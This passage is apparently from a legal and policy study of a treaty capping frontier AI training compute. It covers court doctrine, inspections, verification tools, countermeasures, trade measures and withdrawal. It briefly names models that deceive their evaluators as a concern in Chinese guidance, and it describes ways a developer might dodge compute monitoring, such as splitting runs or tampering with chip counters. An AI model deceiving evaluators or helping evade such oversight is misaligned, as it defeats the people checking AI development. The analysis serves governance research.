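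A sensible compromise is to let the parties adjust the ceiling only within a range written into the treaty, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. Parliaments would approve the range once, and a ceiling outside it would need a full amendment. China's 1990 treaty law requires amendments to follow the same procedure as the original agreement, but China could treat an adjustment within the range as carrying out the treaty rather than amending it.

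### What an American court would do with the new number

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court considered decisions that the ozone treaty's parties had made after the United States joined. The treaty banned production of the pesticide methyl bromide in richer countries from 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. The parties also decided that countries should allow new production only if existing stocks were insufficient. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed too much new production given companies' existing stocks.

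The court ruled for the agency, holding that the parties' decisions were international political commitments, not law that American judges could enforce. Treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because an international body would be making rules for Americans without the procedures the Constitution requires for legislation. The judges avoided those questions by concluding that neither the treaty nor the statute gave the decisions the force of law.

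The ruling therefore does not prevent Congress from giving legal effect to a number that an international body sets. The Clean Air Act, the statute in the case, defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt. It also requires the agency to speed up a chemical's phase-out by regulation if the parties modify the protocol to require it. An American official makes the rule that binds companies, and the companies can challenge it in an American court. The methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to decide how much force an adjustment has in domestic law.

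Congress could do the same for the sample agreement by directing the Secretary of Commerce to change the national ceiling whenever the parties adjusted the international one within the approved range. A company might still argue that Congress had delegated its power to foreigners. In 1988 another appeals court rejected a similar claim about the Lacey Act, which punishes trade in wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, because Congress had chosen to incorporate that law. The precedent is helpful but not decisive, since judges might be more troubled by an international body that includes a rival power than by a foreign fishing rule. American rulemaking can also take a year or more, so Congress would need to set a deadline to keep the United States from breaching the treaty while officials considered public comments.

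### The EU Court and outside decision-makers

EU law is more open than US law to decisions of international bodies. In 1977 the Court of Justice reviewed a plan with Switzerland for a fund that would pay to take surplus Rhine barges out of service. The Court accepted that the European Community could give an international body powers of decision, but it rejected this plan, partly because the plan gave member states a role in running the fund that belonged to the Community. In 1990 the Court held that decisions of a joint council with Turkey were part of Community law, and that a Turkish worker could rely on sufficiently clear ones in court. A European judge might therefore apply a joint body's new ceiling on computing power where an American judge would not.

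The EU's Court of Justice protects what it calls the autonomy of EU law by barring outside bodies from giving the Union's institutions binding interpretations of that law or ruling on how powers are divided between the Union and its member states. In 2014 the Court blocked the Union's plan to join the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the human rights court in Strasbourg might have had to rule on that division. In 2019 it accepted the investment tribunals in the Union's trade agreement with Canada because they would interpret only the agreement and could not question the level of public protection that European legislators had chosen.

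A body that set a FLOP ceiling would probably be compatible with these rulings. The Court would very likely object if the body could give binding rulings on what the AI Act requires of a developer, or decide whether Ireland or the Union had to stop a training run.

### Orders to halt a run

Judges are likely to examine an order to halt a training run much more closely than a ceiling on computing power that applies to every developer, because the order singles out one company, perhaps after it has spent billions. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a regulation freezing a Saudi businessman's assets, so far as it concerned him. The EU had adopted the regulation because the UN Security Council had put him on a sanctions list. The Court held that this did not excuse the failure to tell him the evidence against him, which had left him unable to answer it.

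A developer ordered to stop training could make the same argument, and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process supports a similar claim. The joint body should therefore address its decision to the government concerned, which would issue its own order, give reasons for it and allow the developer to appeal. Giving reasons and hearing an appeal would be difficult if the case rested on secret intelligence that another party had supplied.

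The Security Council's response to this kind of criticism suggests a partial solution. In 2009 it created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests from people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendations to remove a name have taken effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejected them or referred the matter to the Council. A similar reviewer could examine a halted run in confidence.

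How the joint body handles deadlock may matter more than the appeal procedure. Under the cap clause, a run above the ceiling needs approval, so a deadlock stops it. Development would continue during a deadlock under the plan of Scholefield and colleagues, because the institutes must act to pause it. If the United States and China each had a veto, each could block the other's largest runs under the cap clause and protect its own under the Scholefield plan. Miotti and Wasil favour a principle similar to the cap clause, since they would require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before going ahead.

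### Unaccountable power

Under any of these bodies, a few officials might control an important technology while voters had no way to remove them. The United States has already rejected centralised international control of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would create some risk of authoritarian power and give up the American lead in AI, but argue that the present race creates a greater risk of authoritarian control as well as a risk of extinction.

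How persuasive that reply is depends on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is and how broad the proposed powers are. A power to move a ceiling within an approved range is fairly easy to supervise, because anyone can see the number. But Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, so officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to pursue. Their mistakes would be harder to detect, and a ban on publishing such research would face a free-speech challenge under the US Constitution. Governments could reduce the danger by giving the body only the powers it needs to set thresholds and making those powers expire unless national parliaments renew them.

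### Fit with China's political system

Some proposals depend on institutions that China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, relies on national regulators that are independent of political decisions. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party's leadership, and local governments may want to protect developers that bring investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local officials tolerated false emissions data until the central government sent its own inspectors.

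Supporters of a treaty can answer that it needs competent regulators whose work outsiders can check, but that they need not be independent of the government. China's nuclear safety regulator is part of a ministry, and the IAEA has inspected some of the country's civil nuclear sites under an agreement in force since 1989. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, China chooses which sites to offer. The precedent shows that international inspectors can work with Chinese agencies, but it offers little evidence about whether Beijing would open a data centre it preferred to keep secret.

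Current Chinese rules would also need to change. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that no outside evaluator has a continuing right of access while a company trains a model. China's latest AI safety framework is only guidance. It asks developers to validate safety during training and names some of the dangers that worry American researchers, including models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

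China's decision-making would create a problem for any body that had to act quickly. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that Chinese officials avoid communicating with the United States in a crisis until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. A Chinese member of the joint body would probably also need instructions from the leadership before voting. That delay would be tolerable in a vote on a ceiling that takes effect in a year, but not in a vote to halt a run that might become dangerous overnight. For such emergencies, the treaty should require the host government to suspend the run and let the joint body decide afterwards whether it may resume.

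## Inspection, responses to violations and withdrawal

A government that holds its companies below 10^27 FLOP will want to know that the other parties are doing the same. Satellites and customs records can show where large data centres are, but a government needs access to the building or its records to learn what the chips are computing. Most of the largest data centres belong to companies that are not parties to the agreement.

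### Getting a foreign inspector through the door

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the closest model because it also covers a private industry with valuable secrets. Inspectors from the convention's organisation in The Hague routinely visit declared chemical plants. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The convention's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a vote of three quarters of all its members. The inspected state must give enough access to settle the suspicion but may hide secrets unrelated to the convention. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to say how a major power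 would respond to one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues, adopts the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections but reverses the voting rule. An inspection would need consensus in the executive council, so the United States and China could each block inspections at home. Continuous monitoring of declared data centres would partly make up for this. But challenge inspections are mainly needed for undeclared sites, and the convention's rule is much better for those.

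In the United States, inspectors rely on a statute that Congress passed in 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, no inspection may take place without permission from the "United States National Authority", which is the State Department. Officials must then ask for the owner's consent. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the owner refuse for any reason or none, and what happens next depends on the type of inspection:

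- For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. It must show that the plant has to report under the convention and that the organisation chose it by the agreed procedure, but it does not have to suspect anyone.
- For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law.

This follows from the Fourth Amendment, which protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the firm but said a neutral inspection plan would be enough to get a warrant. A few heavily regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, must accept inspections without one, but data centres are probably not among them. British law is simpler, since the Chemical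 Weapons Act 1996 lets a minister authorise an inspection without going to a judge.

Congress could reuse most of the 1998 statute for data centres, but two of its rules would make inspection difficult. Probable cause is hard to establish from outside, because a satellite image of a hot roof shows only that a large computer is running, which is legal. A judge would want evidence more like a whistleblower's account or a cloud provider's records, and Congress would have to make exceeding the cap an offence. The statute also bars inspectors from research data unless the convention requires access to it. That exclusion matters little in a chemical plant, but the training logs that would show whether a developer exceeded the cap are research data, so an AI agreement would have to require access to them expressly.

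### Trade secrets and the President's veto

American chemical companies worried that inspectors would steal their formulas, so Congress restricted inspections to reassure them. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, no sample may go to a laboratory abroad, and the President can reject an individual inspector without court review. A rule for AI similar to the one on samples could require inspectors to analyse training logs on computers inside the United States.

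A company that loses secrets during an inspection can claim compensation from the US government. The U.S. Code requires a year's notice before the claim, which gives diplomats time to seek redress. If the company then makes a plausible case that an inspector took or revealed its information, the government has to disprove it. Once a court has held the United States liable, the inspector responsible faces sanctions for at least ten years, and a foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces them for at least five unless the President waives them. These protections are strong for a chemical formula but look weaker for a frontier model, because the stolen weights could be worth billions of dollars, taxpayers would owe the compensation, and sanctions would not get the weights back.

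Under the U.S. Code, the President can also refuse any inspection of a facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, and its Article IX obliges every party to permit challenge inspections. A refusal would therefore be legal under U.S. law but would still breach the convention, since under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a party cannot use its national law to justify violating a treaty.

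If Congress copied this power into an AI statute, a President could plausibly use it for almost every important site. China would then claim the same right, and neither side could inspect the other's largest data centres. A narrower version might let the President delay an inspection by a few days or route inspectors around a military part of the building.

### What inspectors could check today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor chips, verify claims about them or enforce limits. It found that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature.

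| Usable now | Within reach | Years of research away |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Registers of individual chips | Meters inside chips that count FLOP |
| Power monitoring, for rough estimates | Locating a chip by how long its signals take | Cryptographic proof of what a training run did |
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Identity checks on cloud customers | Off-switches built into chips |

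Ansari cites estimates that leading manufacturers would take between 18 months and four years to develop chip meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Even if the work had begun when the study appeared, widespread metering would arrive between late 2031 and 2034. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but these counters are designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them.

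The usable methods also have limits. Software has identified AI training from power and network readings with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A developer might also split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. An agreement would therefore need a rule for adding the pieces together. It would also need a supporting domestic law, because American cloud companies are generally not allowed to volunteer their customers' records to the government.

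Ansari does not think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing so on thousands is much harder, and inspectors who sample chips could find the damage. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals on nuclear equipment in a similar way, so that inspectors who find a broken one know where to look.

### "We can't verify"

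David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, thinks none of this would work with China. In September 2026 he told Fox News that the United States could check on the Soviet Union during the Cold War but can't check on Chinese AI: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

This seems too strong as a claim about secret data centres. Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips hard to hide because of their size and power use, and think intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to complete 10^27 FLOP. A site small enough to escape notice is therefore a poor way to break the cap, though better chips or several hidden sites working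 together would shorten the time. The reporting clause is easier to evade, because the same 10,000 chips could pass its 10^26 FLOP threshold in under ten months.

Sacks has a better case about known data centres. A company can switch the same chips between serving customers and training a model, and an outside observer may not notice the difference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that checks between rivals would need equipment that detects tampering, and that both sides would have to examine it for hidden backdoors. Expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into the hardware run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board also mentions a data centre that the parties build and guard jointly, which would avoid some of these problems for the most sensitive work.

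Human inspectors with access to power records, chip inventories and job logs would probably be good enough for the cap clause at first. Sacks is closer to being right on claims about test results or new algorithms. The objection also applies to both countries. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. The United States will find that hard to show if it reserves the right to refuse every inspection.

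### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a way to reduce the need for inspection. AI agents would follow a government's instructions except those that would breach a treaty the government had designated. The article argues that states could use such agents to make commitments that are verifiable and carried out automatically, if certain technical and legal problems can be solved. One is whether international law would attribute an agent's acts to the state that deployed it, and the article argues that it should.

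An agent that refused to launch a run of 10^27 FLOP without the joint body's approval would be a useful safeguard inside a developer, but it would be weaker as evidence for a foreign government. That government would have to check that the developer uses this agent, that nobody has altered it, and that no employee starts the run by hand, so most of the inspection problem would remain. The proposal also concentrates on agents that states deploy, whereas the cap clause mainly concerns private companies. The proposal looks more promising for military agents that must obey an agreed limit on cyberattacks.

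### From consultation to countermeasures

A government that suspects a breach can ask for an explanation without first proving the breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the other side ten days to answer. Scher and colleagues would allow 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it.

Some violations need little escalation. The United States and Russia both missed the convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. The other parties accepted additional reports and visits instead of declaring a breach, an arrangement that *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017) calls an informal noncompliance procedure. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. This would be a sensible way to handle late compute reports, but it would be much too slow for a training run that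 ends in a few months.

Stronger responses depend on whether the state itself has broken its promise. Under the cap clause, no party may "allow" a run above the ceiling. If a company hid such a run from its government, the government could argue that it had not allowed it. A duty to "prevent" such runs, with a list of the checks each government must carry out, would close most of this gap.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention permits suspension or termination of a treaty after a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Exceeding the cap would qualify, but one late report probably would not. If the treaty is between two states, the injured party may suspend or terminate it alone. In a larger treaty, the other parties can suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, and a specially affected state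 can suspend it towards the violator. Article 60 also covers treaties in which one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, and a cap on frontier training fits the description well. Under such a treaty, any party other than the violator may suspend its own obligations altogether.

However, the breach must already have happened. In 1992 Hungary terminated a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube because its neighbour was building a canal to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, since Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it actually diverted the water. By the same reasoning, a government that sees an enormous data centre under construction cannot yet suspend the cap. Article 65 then requires written notice and a wait of at least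 three months, except in cases of special urgency. If the other side objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement.

Countermeasures are normally illegal acts that international law excuses because they respond to another state's breach. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for them in 2001. The injured state must first demand compliance and, unless the matter is urgent, give notice and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, aim to bring the other state back into compliance, be reversible as far as possible and stop when the breach stops. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. In 1978, a tribunal applied similar ideas to a dispute in which France had stopped Pan Am from flying passengers on to Paris after a change of plane in London. It found that the United States could respond by threatening to stop Air France's flights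 to Los Angeles.

Starting a run above the cap is a bad countermeasure to another party's breach, because a countermeasure excuses conduct only towards the violator, and the responding state owes compliance with the cap to every other party as well. Suspension under Article 60 is the proper way for a government to free itself from the cap.

### Sanctions, chips and force

Many responses do not require a breach, because a state may generally refuse to trade or cooperate unless it has promised otherwise. National law is then the main constraint. The US President could freeze a foreign developer's assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is better suited to a foreign training run than a domestic one. The European Union can adopt economic sanctions only after the Council decides unanimously under its foreign policy powers. British ministers can impose them by regulation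 under a 2018 statute.

Restricting chip exports is the most direct form of pressure. The Commerce Department claims authority even over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But threatening to cut off chips only works against a country that still receives them. The United States already bars China from buying the most advanced chips, so it has little left to cut off. If an agreement relaxed those controls in return for inspections, the United States could threaten to reimpose them.

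If a violation were referred to the Security Council, it could impose binding sanctions on a smaller country, but the United States or China would veto any sanctions against itself.

Scher and colleagues would let parties sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of non-parties, as a last resort to prevent the development of superintelligence. They base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and even governments that accept a right to strike first usually limit it to an attack that is about to happen. It would be very hard to describe a training run as such an attack. A treaty could not solve this problem, because it cannot take away a non-party's rights. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is also void if it conflicts with a rule from which no state may depart, and lawyers generally count the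 ban on aggression among those rules.

### Trade measures against countries that stay out

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a presumption against selling AI chips to any country that does not join. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans and require each member to treat all other members alike. A member that stayed outside the AI agreement would keep its rights under those rules.

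The usual defence is the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a member take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. Two of these might apply to chips. One covers goods traded to supply a military establishment, so it fits a sale to an army better than a sale to a cloud company. The other covers action taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

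The United States maintains that each WTO member judges its own security and that no panel may review that judgment. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, but only after deciding for itself that the conflict between the two countries was an emergency. In 2022 another panel rejected President Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs because it found no comparably serious situation. Under this approach, a country's refusal to sign an AI treaty would probably not count as an emergency, but a secret run of 10^27 FLOP during a military crisis might.

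Two designs would be easier to defend legally. If the Security Council ordered the restrictions, a separate paragraph of Article XXI would protect them. Otherwise the parties could copy the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which bans trade in certain chemicals with non-parties but exempts a non-party that shows it follows the same rules. A chip ban that exempted any country willing to report its runs and admit inspectors would look much less like discrimination, and the parties could also justify it under the general exception for protecting human life.

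A government that lost such a case might face few consequences. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing it. The United States did this after the steel decision.

### One suspected breach, day by day

Suppose the sample agreement adopts the chemical convention's procedures and timetable. A Chinese company starts a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP at a new site without approval, and the Chinese government knows about it. The site has 400,000 chips that together perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^25 a day. After 20 days, American analysts notice from thermal images that the site has been drawing a steady 560 megawatts. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that suggests 400,000 chips.

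| Day | Event | FLOP completed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The United States asks for an explanation | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 30 | China answers on the last permitted day that the chips serve chatbot users | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 31 | Inspectors arrive in China | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 36 | They enter the site, near the end of the 108 hours allowed | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| 39 | They leave after 84 hours and report a training run | 5.4 × 10^26 |
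| 73 | The run passes the cap | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 145 | The run ends | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| 164 | The ordinary three months' notice of suspension expires | |

The inspectors succeed here with more than a month to spare, but on day 39 the United States can prove little in law. The run has passed 10^26 FLOP, so China owes a report, but the reporting clause has no deadline and China can promise to file the report later. The run has not passed the cap of 10^27 FLOP, and under the Danube case a plan to exceed the cap may not be a breach. The drafters could avoid both problems by requiring a report before a run starts and prohibiting the start of any run planned to exceed the cap.

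On day 40, the United States can still refuse the remaining chip licences, and the President can declare an emergency and freeze the company's American assets. The United States should also demand in writing that China stop the run, because it will need that demand if it takes countermeasures later. From day 73 the breach is clear. The United States could then withhold the test results that it owes China under the sharing clause, which would be proportionate and easy to reverse. EU governments would still be seeking unanimous agreement on sanctions, and China would veto a Security Council resolution.

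If the ordinary notice period applies, suspending the cap itself would come too late, 19 days after the company had finished its model. The United States could claim special urgency, but China would dispute it. A better agreement would contain its own rule, for instance that the other parties may suspend the cap seven days after inspectors confirm a violation.

If the site were in Texas, the inspectors might not get in by day 36. The owner could refuse them entry, and the government would then need to show a judge probable cause. The President could also turn the inspectors away.

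Governments have also been slow to act on breaches they were sure about. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty banned, but did not leave the treaty until August 2019. If algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a five-year delay would make a fixed ceiling on computation 243 times less restrictive.

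### Leaving lawfully

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty is silent, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The sample agreement has no withdrawal clause. A party that wanted to leave would have to argue that security treaties normally allow withdrawal. Most modern ones do, but they include an express clause allowing it.

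Article 62 provides a narrower ground for withdrawal, a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks the most likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. A member would have good reason to leave then, but Article 62 would be hard to argue because anyone drafting an AI treaty today would foresee that possibility. Better algorithms are even easier to foresee. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's reliance on political change and new environmental knowledge, and stressed that Article 62 applies only in exceptional cases.

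Finke also surveyed eight cases, mostly arms control agreements but also the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, to see when they were supposed to end because they had succeeded. None sets specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early, often because "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

Even when a treaty has a withdrawal clause, states can disagree about whether a party has left. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still do not accept that it left.

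For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the ceiling. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This seems more realistic than trying to define safety in the initial agreement, though a party that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the fifth year preparing for a race.

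### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. This is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that other researchers analysed, so most of those agreements require longer. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months, the 1972 treaty on missile defences required six, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

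The figure is based on how long data centres take to build. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest completed build-out of a frontier facility took about four months. A member that gave notice of withdrawal when construction began would be free from the cap by the time even the fastest builder finished.

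This works for a member that notices the site immediately. If the member took two months to discover it and decide what to do, the outsider could have a two-month head start. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes only 29 days with a million chips. If a builder needed 12 months, the same member would have six months to spare.

For the parties that stay, however, four months' notice leaves little time to negotiate or prepare. The cap clause limits training but not the construction of data centres, so a member could give notice, build for four months and start a training run above the cap on the day it left. The United States and China already have very large sites and might not need to build at all. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government that had decided to leave because its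 supreme interests were in danger would be unlikely to do that.

The parties could require 12 months' notice of withdrawal in general, but only four months' if inspectors or the joint body confirm that an outsider is building a site capable of exceeding the cap.

### The President's disputed power to withdraw

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In the 19th century Congress and the President usually shared the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Presidents began to act alone in 1899, when the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland, and this became the normal practice during the 20th century.

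Those who think Congress must take part in withdrawing from a treaty point out that the Constitution makes both treaties and statutes the supreme law of the land, and a President cannot repeal a statute alone. Defenders of presidential power compare treaties with appointments, since a President needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials but can dismiss many of them without it. Most scholars appear to accept that a President may withdraw if international law permits it and Congress has not forbidden it.

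The current dispute is over whether the President can withdraw from a treaty when Congress has forbidden it. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before the United States could give notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which covers surveillance flights. The first Trump administration left without complying, and in 2020 the Justice Department concluded that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the President. Congress took the opposite view in 2023, when it prohibited the President from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an Act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service believes this is the first statute of its kind.

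If a President defied the NATO statute, a court would probably apply Justice Jackson's test from the steel case, under which presidential power is weakest when Congress has expressly prohibited the action. The Supreme Court dismissed the challenge to President Carter's termination of the Taiwan defence treaty, but no such statute existed then. A 2012 ruling suggests that judges may now be more willing to decide a direct conflict between a statute and a claim of presidential power. The bigger obstacle is finding someone who can sue. A challenger must show a personal harm that a court can remedy, and members of Congress have often failed to meet this requirement.

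Congress could put a similar prohibition in the statute that implements the sample agreement. This would reassure other governments somewhat, though they could not count on an American court to enforce the prohibition. The cap on companies is more durable because, as in Britain, it would remain in force after withdrawal from the agreement unless the statute that created it provided otherwise.
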